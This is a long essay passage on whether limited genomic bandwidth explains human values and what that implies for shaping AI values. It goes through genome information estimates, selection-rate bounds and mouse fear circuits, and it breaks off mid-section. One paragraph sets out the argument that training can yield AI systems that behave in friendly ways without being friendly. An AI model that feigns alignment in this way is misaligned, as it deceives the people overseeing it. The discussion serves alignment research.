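# Precise innate motivations and the claim that genomic bandwidth limits how values are shaped

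## The bandwidth argument and the reply from innate motivations

Innate motivations are drives, such as hunger, fear and sexual desire, that people and other animals get from their genes without being taught. Natural selection could produce these drives only by changing genomes, which hold far less information than the brains they help to build. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think this narrow channel, or limited genomic bandwidth, explains why humans do not care about spreading their genes. AI training has no such bottleneck, so they expect it to shape the values of AI systems more precisely. Innate drives are a problem for that explanation, because genomes produce several of them very reliably.

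### Selection, fitness and gradient descent

Heritable differences that lead organisms to leave more descendants become more common. Over many generations this amounts to a crude search, in which random mutation supplies the candidates and reproduction keeps the better ones. The score is inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effect on relatives who share them. A childless aunt who keeps her sister's children alive through a famine still raises her inclusive fitness. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objects to calling fitness a goal because nobody sets this score and nothing in the process aims at it.

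Gradient descent is the method that trains modern neural networks. A network contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the network does on a batch of training examples. For each weight $w_i$ the training program works out how the loss $L$ would change if that weight alone were slightly different, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

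$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. On every batch, each weight gets its own correction, the per-parameter gradient, and the largest language models have billions or trillions of weights.

Evolution and gradient descent are more alike than this suggests. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, analysed a simple genetic algorithm that makes mutated copies of a parent and keeps the best candidate, parent included. He showed that when the mutations are very small, the algorithm behaves like gradient descent with a cap on the step size and added random noise, so on average it follows the gradient. If both methods worked on the same set of numbers, they would push in roughly the same direction, though evolution would do so much less steadily. The contrast between evolution and AI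 training therefore has to rest on noise, on speed, and above all on the fact that evolution changes a genome while training changes the network itself.

The worry about AI starts from the human case: selection "trained" humans for fitness, in the loose sense above, and they came to want ice cream, friends, and sex with contraception. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* describes an inference that many people draw from this. In the one known case of a process producing general intelligence, the product did not adopt the target of the process, so AI systems should not be expected to adopt their training targets by default. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, complains that people conflate two claims. The more modest claim is that humans regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. The other is that if an AI's objectives included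 goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The bandwidth argument does not dispute the modest claim and is directed against the inference from humans to AI.

### The bandwidth argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, give the fullest version. They run the AI company Mechanize, and they were answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book in which Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky predict that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In steps, the argument runs:

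1. Natural selection can change an animal's motives only by changing genomes.
2. A genome carries very little information compared with a brain.
3. Selection could therefore shape motives only crudely, so it is no surprise that humans lack a desire for genetic fitness.
4. Gradient descent corrects every weight in a network directly.
5. AI training can therefore shape values more precisely than selection shaped human ones.

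Barnett and colleagues believe more or less all of this. They call selection's power over specific motives "coarse-grained" and point out that the genome contains nothing an organism learns during its life. They think human learning is a better comparison for gradient descent, since both act directly on the connections that determine behaviour. For example, someone raised in a culture where everybody regards lending at interest as immoral will very probably regard it as immoral too. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, and it concerns a moral opinion, which may be easier to instil than a drive.

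*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, another answer to the same book, draws a similar contrast. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent adjusts each weight on each training example. The essay also argues that gradient descent can give a network complicated concepts, such as human welfare, that breeders could hardly get into a dog's genome. But it concedes that a network with a concept of human welfare need not be motivated by it, and that connecting the concept to the network's motives takes further training.

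Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, accept most of the facts but draw the opposite conclusion. They agree that selection had to work through a small genome and that gradient descent adjusts every parameter. On their account, though, the small genome helped make humans truly friendly. Our ancestors benefited from seeming like good friends, and a few genes could not hold a complete guide to deception, so the simplest way for selection to produce convincing friends was to produce real ones. Gradient descent can instill a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour in many ways that involve no friendliness. If that is right, closely controlling what an AI does is not enough to closely control what it wants. However, the account of friendship is a guess about prehistory,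 and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that biologists are still guessing about how such traits evolved.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, is an optimist like Barnett and colleagues but argues from a different premise. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he grants that there is an information bottleneck but says the "bigger difference" is that selection worked on the brain's learning process and reward circuitry, and values then formed within each lifetime from whatever experience came along. He compares the genome to an AI's training code, which selection edits, and the brain's connections to the trained weights, which gradient descent edits. Pope likens expecting selection to produce a desire for fitness to expecting to land a plane at a particular airport by choosing the shape of its fuselage before takeoff. In *Evolution provides no evidence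 for the sharp left turn* (2023), he adds that death erases what each generation has learned, except what culture passes on. At two updates a second for twenty years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of selection.

Low capacity and indirect action are separate handicaps, and either can occur without the other. Pope mentions, for another purpose, an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters in a network of nearly 30 million. That channel was narrow but acted directly on the finished network (though choosing what the 40 numbers control also takes information). A programmer who writes a million lines of training code has ample capacity but no direct control over the weights. Barnett and colleagues slide from capacity to directness when they compare evolution to training an algorithm that in turn trains a network. That comparison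 would hold for a genome of any size, so long as the genome left the values to learning.

A precise innate drive that came through a small genome is evidence against the claim about capacity, but it is weaker evidence against Pope's claim. He already allows that the genome can influence people's values through their reward circuits, and denies only that it sets those values directly.

### The reply from innate motivations

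The most striking evidence is human sexual desire, which Beren Millidge described three years before Barnett and colleagues wrote. In Millidge (2022), *Human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment*, he points out that almost everyone develops sexual desire, usually before any sexual experience, and that it switches on around puberty, after a decade of learning that selection has no control over. Hormones drive much of the change, and he describes them as "incredibly low-bandwidth" and too diffuse to rewire particular synapses. In the discussion under the essay, he called the case an existence proof that fairly robust drives can enter an agent through "a very low bandwidth channel".

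Fears and parental care could stand in for sex here. Put generally, and turned against the bandwidth argument (which was not Millidge's purpose), the reply is:

1. Genomes reliably install some specific motives.
2. Selection had to send those motives through the same narrow channel as everything else.
3. A narrow channel therefore does not, by itself, rule out precise motives.
4. Something other than narrowness must then explain why humans have no desire for genetic fitness.

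The first three steps look sound to the extent that the examples hold up. The last step has a gap, because we can observe only the drives that the genome managed to encode, and perhaps it managed to encode them because they took little information to specify. Millidge himself concludes that the sex drive must be relatively simple, and Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, thinks that the genome hardcodes only relatively simple machinery in general. A defender of the bandwidth argument can therefore make a weaker claim, that small genomes transmit simple motives well but complicated ones badly, and that a desire for genetic fitness is complicated.

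Whether that retreat works depends on description length, the number of bits needed to specify something given what is already built. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky gives empathy as an example. Suppose that a brain already predicts other people by briefly pretending to be them. A very small further circuit, one that lets the brain feel what it imagines the other person feeling, is then enough to make somebody wince when a rock lands on another person's foot. That reaction takes few bits to add to the existing machinery, though it would take a great many to describe from scratch. So we can't tell how many bits a motive requires from how sophisticated it looks, and this includes a desire for fitness. Rival explanations of why that desire is absent, such as ancestral humans having no concept of genetic fitness to attach it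 to, don't depend on it requiring many bits.

### What "bandwidth" and "precision" mean

Millidge and his would-be opponents also mean different things by bandwidth. Barnett and colleagues mean storage, the number of bits a genome can hold. Yudkowsky and Soares mean both storage and the selection rate, the number of bits that selection can add to a genome in one generation, which they put at a handful. Millidge's remark about hormones is instead about signal, meaning what a hormone or a reward pathway can convey to the brain during life. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes something similar, hard-wired brain circuits that use "supervision signals" to teach the parts of the brain that learn.

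A signal can carry much less information than the animal needs to have stored in order to respond to it. Some animals grow a thicker coat when the weather turns cold, and Yudkowsky remarked to Alexander that this takes more innate complexity than growing a thick coat regardless. The cold conveys almost no information. The animal already has all the information about how to make fur, along with a sensor and a switch. A hormone at puberty may well work the same way. If so, a signal that carries little information can trigger a drive, but we still don't know how much storage the drive takes up. Millidge's other argument addresses this. He argues that people inherit the wish for sex but have to learn how to obtain it, so the inherited part is probably small. This is a reasonable inference, but it is based on what the genome leaves out rather than on a count of bits.

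"Precision" is equally ambiguous. It can mean reliability (nearly every individual ends up with the motive), specificity (the motive picks out a narrow target) or robustness (the motive survives when the environment changes). The human liking for ice cream shows how much these can differ. It is very reliable, because human reward circuits respond to sugar, fat and salt. But it is not very specific, because those circuits respond to any food with enough of the three, whether or not it is good for the person eating it. It is also robust, having survived the move to a world of supermarkets, although it is no longer connected with healthy eating.

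The same two points apply to sexual desire. Millidge counts it as robust because people still want sex in surroundings quite unlike those of their ancestors, even though contraception has largely separated sex from having children. A reader objected under the essay that the drive is therefore still an imperfect proxy (a goal that went with genetic fitness in ancestral conditions) and does not aim at fitness at all. Both are right, because Millidge is describing the drive itself and the reader is describing its connection to fitness.

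So the evidence only partly addresses the argument it is meant to refute. Millidge's case is strongest on reliability, but when Barnett and colleagues call selection coarse-grained, they are mostly denying specificity. People who worry about a powerful AI want to know about robustness in the sense Millidge's critic had in mind, which is whether the AI's motives will still lead to what its developers wanted once circumstances change.

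### Encouragement or warning

Millidge finds the human sex drive encouraging. He argues that if evolution could blindly install a strong and lasting drive with so little information, in a brain whose experience it could not control, then engineers can probably do at least as well with their first human-level systems, because they have far more control over design and training. He limits the claim to the period before such systems begin to improve themselves. But the example shows only that installing such a drive is possible. Engineers cannot use it to predict which drive a given training run will produce, and evolution had a very long time and countless failed organisms to work with.

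The same premises also support a more pessimistic reading. If limited bandwidth was not what kept selection from giving humans a desire for fitness, then whatever did prevent it may still be present when bandwidth is high, and gradient descent's ability to correct every weight is no longer much of a reason to expect better values. This implies only that more bandwidth need not help, which is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Soares's view that it could make things worse.

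The two readings are compatible. A good drive might need little information, and even a great deal of information might not guarantee one. Barnett and colleagues could still reply that the values developers want in an AI may be far more intricate than a taste for sugar or a desire for sex, and that a wide channel could be necessary for intricate values even if it is not sufficient. The strength of this version of their argument depends on how much information the known innate drives take up and how much a genome has to spare.

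## How much information the genome holds and selection can add

### Storage

It takes one multiplication to work out the genome's storage. Human DNA is about 3.1 billion bases long. Each base is one of four chemical letters, and picking one letter out of four takes two bits:

$$3.1 \times 10^{9} \times 2 = 6.2 \times 10^{9} \text{ bits}$$

That is about 775 megabytes. (Everyone carries two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are so alike that the second adds very little.)

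Much of this sequence is probably filler. To estimate how much is useful, biologists look for stretches of DNA under purifying selection, where small changes tend to lower fitness. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, estimate that at least 7% of the human sequence is under such selection. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, put the share under detectable selection at less than 15%. Seven percent of roughly 700 megabytes is 49 megabytes, or about 390 million bits, enough for the text of some 80 English books.

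Peck and Waxman themselves call the 49 megabytes naive, and they use a standard simulation, the NK model, to explain why. The simulation starts with a random genome and keeps one helpful mutation after another until no single change helps. If every site acts independently, each site ends up with its best letter, which means changing about three-quarters of the letters. If the effect of each site depends on all the others, the population gets stuck after roughly $\ln(3L-1)$ improvements, where $L$ is the length of the genome. That is about 17 improvements for a bacterium with five million bases. Any further single change would do harm, so counting constrained sites would give ten million bits for this genome, even though selection has changed only about 17 letters and the rest are still random.

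Real genomes fall somewhere between these extremes, so the count of constrained sites may be too high. It may also be too low, because stretches with no detectable selection could together hold a lot of information if selection acts very weakly on each site, as Hledík and colleagues point out. The figure of 390 million bits is therefore a working estimate, not an upper or lower bound.

The brain's side of the comparison comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, asks how many bits it would take to list every synapse, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least $10^{3}$ synapses each. To say where one synapse leads, the list has to pick one neuron out of $10^{11}$, which takes about 37 bits:

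$$10^{14} \times \log_2 10^{11} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

This is about 600,000 times what the whole genome can hold, and nearly ten million times the 390 million bits. *Lost in translation* uses a much lower estimate of one bit per synapse and still gets $10^{14}$ bits, about 16,000 times what the genome can hold. Small animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them would need about 90,000 bits, while its genome could hold about 200 million.

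The bandwidth argument is right that a human genome carries very little information compared with a human brain. But a list of the brain's synapses is a poor benchmark for a motive, because a large share of them store what a person has learned, such as faces, words and the way home, which no one expects genes to supply. The relevant quantity is the number of bits a drive needs, and brain size sets no minimum for that.

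### Large networks from short descriptions

Zador concludes from the gap that genomes must contain rules for wiring a brain, because they can't contain the wiring diagram. A rule can be far shorter than the wiring it produces. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" lays out a grid of any size, though a brain wired only by that rule wouldn't be capable of much. He also thinks most animal behaviour is innate, citing colts that walk within hours of birth and spiders that hatch ready to hunt, so the rules must be able to produce quite specific abilities. He suggests that a small genome may be useful, because it favours general wiring patterns over ones that fit only past conditions. He mentions that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours as a hint that the limit isn't forced on animals, though a longer genome need not hold more useful information.

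Zador and his colleagues later tested part of this on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They used a large "p-network" (for phenotype) that does the task and a small "g-network" (for genome) that only generates the p-network's weights. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, which stands in for the molecules that mark a real neuron's surface. Given the labels of two neurons, the g-network returns the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all of the p-network's weights.

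Training alternates between the two networks. The researchers briefly train the p-network on its task, then train the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights, which it is too small to do exactly. They rebuild the p-network from this imperfect copy and repeat the cycle, 500 times in the simplest experiment. At the end, they test a newly built p-network before it has any training of its own, as their equivalent of a newborn animal.

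| Task | Weights and other parameters in the p-network | Compression | Score before any training | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| The video game BeamRider | about 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained level | – |

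Guessing would score 10% on both the digits and the photographs. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the initial score fell to the level of guessing, so the g-network had captured how the weights were arranged, not just their typical sizes.

These compression ratios are well short of the 600,000-fold that a human genome would need to specify every connection in a brain. They needn't reach it, though, since the genome leaves much of the wiring to experience. The smallest workable g-network also grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger p-networks should allow larger ratios. A more serious limitation is that Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent throughout and copied what each p-network had learned back into its "genome", which real animals cannot do. Their experiments show that short descriptions of working networks exist,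 but not whether random mutation would find them. Recognising a digit is also a skill, which may be easier or harder to compress than a motive.

One of their experiments does concern something like a motive. In HalfCheetah, a simulated animal gets a reward for moving forward quickly, and ordinary networks often learned to collect it by tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs. Networks that started from a compressed description ran normally, and when the researchers increased gravity by half, those networks adapted faster than uncompressed ones. This fits Zador's idea that a bottleneck discourages brittle tricks. It is also evidence against the assumption that more direct control over a network's weights always brings its behaviour closer to what the designer intended. But the compression was only about fivefold, and the benefit didn't appear in every test. Starting from a description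 compressed on handwritten digits slightly slowed a network's learning to recognise clothes.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a network built from copies of one module. Each module is a "reservoir", a group of interconnected neurons whose internal connections stay fixed. The network learns mainly by adjusting the links between modules and a simple readout at the end. One of its tasks was to determine whether the last few digits in a stream of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s. Each time the network mastered one length, the researchers added another copy of the module for the next length.

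With 80 neurons per module, each new link between modules contains 6,400 weights, and direct training has to learn all of them. Hamidi and colleagues instead had a small g-network generate the links. It needed almost the same number of parameters however many modules they added. With smaller modules, the generated links also withstood random disturbance better. This method again used gradient descent, and some of the g-networks were slow to start learning. Still, it illustrates that extra copies of an existing part of a brain take almost no additional information to describe, so the genome mainly needs information for parts that differ.

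In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) propose more generally that the genome is a generative model of the organism. They borrow the idea from autoencoders, neural networks that can compress pictures of horses, for example, through a narrow middle layer and then expand the result into new pictures of horses. Individual numbers in the middle layer don't correspond to legs or manes, but together they are enough for the second half of the network, the decoder, to produce a picture of a horse. In the analogy, evolution does the compressing, the genome is the middle layer, and the developing embryo is the decoder.

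If Mitchell and Cheney are right, we can't measure the information behind a fear of snakes by counting the letters in one stretch of DNA, because the information about any one trait is spread over many sites that also do other things. The genome also doesn't have to encode the physics that makes cells fold and stick together, just as a cake recipe doesn't have to explain the chemistry of baking. But their account is an analogy and gives no bit counts. They also note that an embryo has to build its own decoder as it develops, so the genome has to encode part of the decoder too.

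### How fast selection can add information

Even a roomy genome is of little use if selection fills it too slowly. The simplest limit on the selection rate comes from counting deaths. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of each generation lives to breed and that selection picks the best genotypes without error. A genotype that makes up a fraction $f$ of the newborns can then make up at most $f/s$ of the breeders. In bits, the gain is at most

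$$\log_2 \frac{f}{s} - \log_2 f = \log_2 \frac{1}{s}$$

If two parents have 16 children and two of them survive, $s$ is 1/8 and the limit is three bits per generation. If half the children survive, the limit is one bit. A combination of letters that chance would produce once in $2^B$ tries takes $B$ bits to specify, so selection needs at least $B / \log_2(1/s)$ generations to make that combination universal.

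In practice, selection adds less information than this limit allows, because many animals die of bad luck. The limit also applies to the whole gene pool, so all traits have to share it. If all the deaths in one generation select for resistance to a new disease, none are left to improve a fear of snakes.

Hledík and colleagues trace limits of this kind to the population geneticist Motoo Kimura, who described natural selection as the accumulation of genetic information in 1961, and to Robert Worden's 1995 paper *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. In a postscript with the same title, Worden (2022) restates his result that the information expressed in some part of an organism can't grow faster than the selection on that part allows. He puts the usual rate at a small fraction of a bit per generation.

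Yudkowsky took the same reasoning further in his 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He argued that a mammalian gene pool gains at most about one bit per generation and that copying errors then limit the total. Mammals miscopy roughly one base in $10^8$ per generation. Selection has to remove the harmful errors, and he calculated that one bit of selection could protect only about $10^8$ meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. He wrote a simulation to check this, but it didn't give the expected result. The computer engineer Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population could sustain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would allow the entire genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note advising readers not to cite his calculation.

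The physicist David MacKay had already worked out in his 2003 textbook on information theory that the missing factor was sex. Imagine a genome with 10,000 sites, each of which comes in a good and a bad version. Each individual has the good version at a random half of the sites. The number of good sites then varies between individuals, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000}/2 = 50$. If only the better half of the population breeds, the breeders have on average about 40 more good sites than the population average. Without sex, a population can't repeat this gain for long, because it soon consists of copies of a few lucky individuals and has to wait for new mutations. Sex reshuffles the genes and restores the variation, so selection can make a similar gain in the next generation.

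In MacKay's model, the gain per generation is of the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits, where $G$ is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 390 million bits, that is about 20,000 bits per generation, far more than Worden's fraction of a bit. However, each site in the model adds to fitness independently. In all real organisms sites interact, and Peck and Waxman's stuck bacterium illustrates what can happen when they do.

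Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound that covers both situations. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probable make-up of a population away from what mutation and chance alone would produce. They measure the cost of selection by how unequally individuals reproduce. If genotype $g$ makes up a share $x_g$ of the population and leaves $w_g$ times the average number of offspring, the cost is

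$$C = \sum_g x_g\, w_g \log_2 w_g$$

When half the population breeds and the rest leave no offspring, $C$ is exactly one bit, the same as the simple limit. But the information gained in a generation can be as high as $kNC$, where $N$ is the population size and $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction with selection on both parents. The old limits were therefore too strict by a factor of up to $N$.

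A population gets near the higher bound only when selection on each site is weak. If selection is so strong that only carriers of a new gene variant breed, the variant takes over in one generation, but most of that selection only speeds up the spread, and the speed leaves no trace in the genome. Weak selection changes the odds very slightly at each of many births, and nearly all of its effect is on which variant wins in the end. Hledík and colleagues give an example with an effective population of 10,000 and a small cost of selection, 0.03 bits. The bound is then 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. They think this probably never happened, because some selection was surely strong and some was reversed when conditions changed.

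Keeping information also costs something, because mutation keeps damaging it. Early estimates put the limit at about $1/\mu$ working sites, where $\mu$ is the mutation rate per site, and this is where a figure like Yudkowsky's $10^8$ bases comes from. With weak selection and free recombination, Hledík and colleagues find that a population can maintain about

$$\frac{N}{\mu(1 + 4N\mu)}$$

bits per unit of cost. They simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, where selection favoured the better version of each site only slightly. Each site held less than a tenth of a bit, yet together they held 88 bits, at a cost of just 0.0012 bits per generation. Using 10,000 individuals and a mutation rate of $10^{-8}$, the formula gives about $10^{12}$ bits per unit of cost, more than a hundred times what the human genome could store. So in theory a sexual population would run out of genome before it ran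 out of selection to maintain it, although interactions between sites would lower the figure.

This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that selection adds only a handful of bits per generation, if they mean it as a law. It may still be a fair description of what usually happens. Yudkowsky remarked in 2007 that about a bit per generation fits the observed pace of evolution, and none of the theory contradicts that.

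### Where the detail goes

If the genome needs more information to specify parts that differ, the variety of cell types across the brain should show where that information is used. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, think it does. They reviewed recent atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort neurons into thousands of types according to which genes each cell has switched on. The greatest variety is deep in the brain, in places such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which have far fewer neurons than the cortex. Neuroscientists had long expected to find most of the variety in the cortex, and one influential guess gave it as many as 1,000 types.

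Chen and Macosko explain this by dividing the brain in two. The learning subsystem consists of the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, and its content comes mostly from experience. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, handles reflexes and basic bodily functions and supplies the drives and rewards that guide learning. They propose that both follow power laws, in which the number of cell types $T$ depends on the number of neurons $n$:

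$$T \propto n^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is well below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. To illustrate with hypothetical values, ten times as many neurons would mean roughly 25% more types if $\alpha$ were 0.1, and nearly thirteen times as many if it were 1.1. The low exponent in the learning subsystem would help explain how the human cortex could double in size compared with the chimpanzee's in only six million years, since evolution mostly had to make more copies of what was already there.

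The steering subsystem can't economise like that, because its jobs have little in common. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles in the head to contract in the right order, and the circuit that controls them has to coordinate with breathing so that food doesn't go into the lungs. None of that machinery would be much use for thirst. Chen and Macosko also cite rodent experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itching, nausea or something like the experience of being alone.

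The observed unequal distribution of cell types fits well with the hypothesis that much of the genome's information about the brain specifies the regions where drives originate. If that hypothesis is correct, averaging the genome's capacity over all the brain's synapses badly understates how much detail is available for motives.

The number of cell types is a poor measure of information because a type doesn't correspond to a fixed number of bits. Thirteen genes that can each be on or off have 8,192 possible combinations, so in principle a few genes could label every type in the atlases. Specifying what those cells connect to and how strongly they respond might take far more information than labeling them. The number of types also depends on how finely researchers divide their data. And many types in the brainstem have nothing to do with motives, since they help control functions such as breathing.

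### What a drive might cost

A made-up example gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a brain has 5,300 cell types, in keeping with the thousands in the mouse atlases, and that a drive consists of instructions to connect to ten of them. Picking one type out of 5,300 takes about 12.4 bits. Allow another four bits for each connection, one to say whether it excites or inhibits and three to choose among eight strengths:

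$$10 \times (\log_2 5300 + 4) \approx 164 \text{ bits}$$

(A code that ignored the order of the ten types, which doesn't matter, could save about 22 bits.) A thousand such drives would take 164,000 bits, or about 20 kilobytes. That is less than 0.003% of the genome's total storage and about 0.04% of the 390 million bits in constrained sites.

The number of generations needed depends heavily on which selection rate is right. The table assumes that selection acts on nothing else during those generations.

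| Selection rate | Bits per generation | Generations needed for 164,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| A small fraction of a bit, as Worden suggests (here 0.1) | 0.1 | 1,640,000 |
| The simple limit when half of each generation breeds | 1 | 164,000 |
| The bound in the example from Hledík and colleagues | 600 | about 270 |

Zador dates the first placental mammals to about 100 million years ago. At an average of five years per generation, which is a rough guess, that makes 20 million generations, and selection would need only about 8% of them even at the slowest rate in the table. Chen and Macosko give six million years for the growth of the human cortex, or 300,000 generations at 20 years each. At the slowest rate, selection could have added fewer than 200 such drives in that time, even if it had done nothing else. Human drives that are much older than our species are therefore easier to explain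 than ones that only humans have.

The example could easily be wrong by a large factor. If each drive needed a hundred times as much information, a thousand drives would still take up only about 4% of the constrained sites. But at one bit per generation, selection would need 16.4 million generations to add that information, which is most of the history of placental mammals. The selection rate is therefore more likely than storage to be a problem, and only if the stricter limits are close to correct. Barnett and colleagues base their argument mainly on storage, which is the weaker constraint by these estimates.

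The 164-bit figure also assumes a developmental system that already produces all 5,300 cell types and gives each one a molecular address that a growing nerve fibre can find. Shuvaev and colleagues made a similar assumption when they gave every neuron a label that the g-network didn't have to store. The figure counts only the information needed to add a drive once the genome already encodes these addresses and any circuits that detect a predator or a mate. The example also applies only to targets that development creates. A person's concept of a friend, or of genetic fitness, has no address of this kind, because it forms during life out of cells that could have come to represent something else.

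A breeding experiment with mice gives some idea of how small such additions can be. Oldfield mice dig burrows with a long entrance tunnel and an escape tunnel, while the closely related deer mice dig short, simple ones. Zador notes that mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents, so parenting doesn't explain the difference. Jesse Weber, Brant Peterson and Hopi Hoekstra crossed the two species in 2013 and bred the hybrids back to deer mice. Some offspring inherited one feature of the oldfield burrow without the other. The researchers linked the length of the entrance tunnel to at least three regions of the genome and the escape tunnel to one.

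Suppose, again for illustration, that each of these four regions contained a single changed letter. Locating one letter in the genome takes slightly under 32 bits, and specifying its replacement takes two more, so all four changes would require about 134 bits. The real number could be much higher, since each region covers many letters and could contain several changes.

Either way, this is the amount of information needed to specify the difference between two instincts, not burrowing as a whole. Both species already know how to dig, when to dig and where to stop, and a cross can't detect the genes for any of that if the two species share them. Similarly, someone could change the tunnel length in a builder's manual by editing one number, and you couldn't tell from the edit how long the manual is. But the selection rate depends on the size of the edit. The ancestors of oldfield mice could presumably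 dig already, so selection had to supply only the changes that made their burrows longer and added a second way out.

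## Fear and disgust

Running from a hawk is a simpler instinct than digging a burrow, and neuroscientists have traced much of the circuit behind it. It is the simplest kind of motive a genome can encode, in which a sensory cue makes the animal avoid something. Many fears and some forms of disgust seem to work this way. But some well-known examples, including the fear of snakes, are mostly a readiness to learn, so they are weaker evidence against the bandwidth argument.

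### How a mouse escapes from a shadow

In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, Yilmaz and Meister (2013) put mice in a box with a computer screen for a ceiling and a shelter in one corner. They imitated an attacking hawk by showing a black disc on the screen that grew to ten times its original width in a quarter of a second, 15 times in a row. Most of the ten mice ran to the shelter, and the others froze. Three of the runners set off before the disc had finished growing. The mice reacted the first time they saw the disc, so they must have an innate detector, a circuit that recognises a cue without having learned it.

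Mice responded much less to other displays. None fled when the screen was under the floor. A white disc that grew, a white disc that shrank and a disc that darkened without growing sometimes sent a mouse to the shelter, but never within a second. Mice fled within a second when the original disc expanded at 35 degrees per second, but not when it expanded ten times faster or slower. A moving pattern behind the disc also made quick escapes rarer.

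The signal starts in the retina, which in a mouse has about 20 kinds of output cell, each responding to a different feature of the scene. One kind, the transient OFF-alpha cell, fires strongly when a dark shape expands. Each of these cells covers only about ten degrees of the mouse's view. *Retinal Electrical Synapses Prime Neighbor Cells to Amplify Looming Related Threat Signals* suggests that electrical connections between neighbours help recruit more cells as the dark shape grows. In *Specific retinal neurons regulate context-dependent defensive responses to visual threat*, researchers destroyed alpha cells in some mice. About 40% of those mice froze instead of entering an available shelter, compared with about 8% of normal mice. When there was no shelter, losing the cells did not significantly change freezing, so freezing probably depends on other cells.

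Nerve fibres run straight from the retina to the superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain. Stimulating the colliculus produces defensive behaviour and damaging it weakens such behaviour, according to *The neural circuits of innate fear*. The colliculus connects directly to the periaqueductal grey, a region deeper in the midbrain that starts the mouse's escape run. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* describes the whole route as a short path from detection to escape. Everything after the eye lies in the brainstem, which is part of the steering subsystem. To flee, the mouse doesn't need the concepts of a hawk or of death, which it would have to learn.

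The last stage can also be inhibited. Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, studied inhibitory neurons in the upper, or dorsal, part of the periaqueductal grey. These neurons fire steadily even in brain slices where drugs block their inputs, and they inhibit the neighbouring cells that start an escape. When the researchers used light to activate the inhibitory neurons just as a threat appeared, the chance of escape fell from 88% to 13%. When they silenced the same neurons during a faint threat, the chance of escape rose from 28% to 78%. Activating the neurons mid-run made mice stop before they reached the shelter.

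This circuit may need very little information of its own. Mice use their retinas for many other purposes, so the 20 kinds of output cell are already there, and picking one of them takes

$$\log_2 20 \approx 4.3 \text{ bits}$$

If six more connections completed the circuit, at the earlier figure of about 16 bits each, the total would be roughly 100 bits. That is probably too low, because more than one kind of retinal cell takes part and, as Yilmaz and Meister acknowledge, some of the selectivity could arise deeper in the brain. But even a thousand times as many bits would fit easily into a genome.

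Even this reaction varies. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice fled in 75% of trials when the disc was overhead but in only 53% when it was at their side. Yilmaz and Meister moved their laboratory from Harvard to Caltech during their study. The Harvard mice always fled, but some of the Caltech mice froze, and Yilmaz and Meister suspect that housing caused the difference. An innate motive can also take time to develop after birth. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, 11 of 12 mice tested at 16 days old, a few days after their eyes had opened, didn't flee. Some of the 11 froze, and mice at that age still moved slowly and clumsily in general.

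### Two species with different thresholds

Oldfield mice and deer mice, the species that dig different burrows, also react differently to a looming shadow. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, tested animals born in the laboratory to wild-derived stock. They simulated the shadow with a disc and varied its contrast with the background to make the threat more or less intense.

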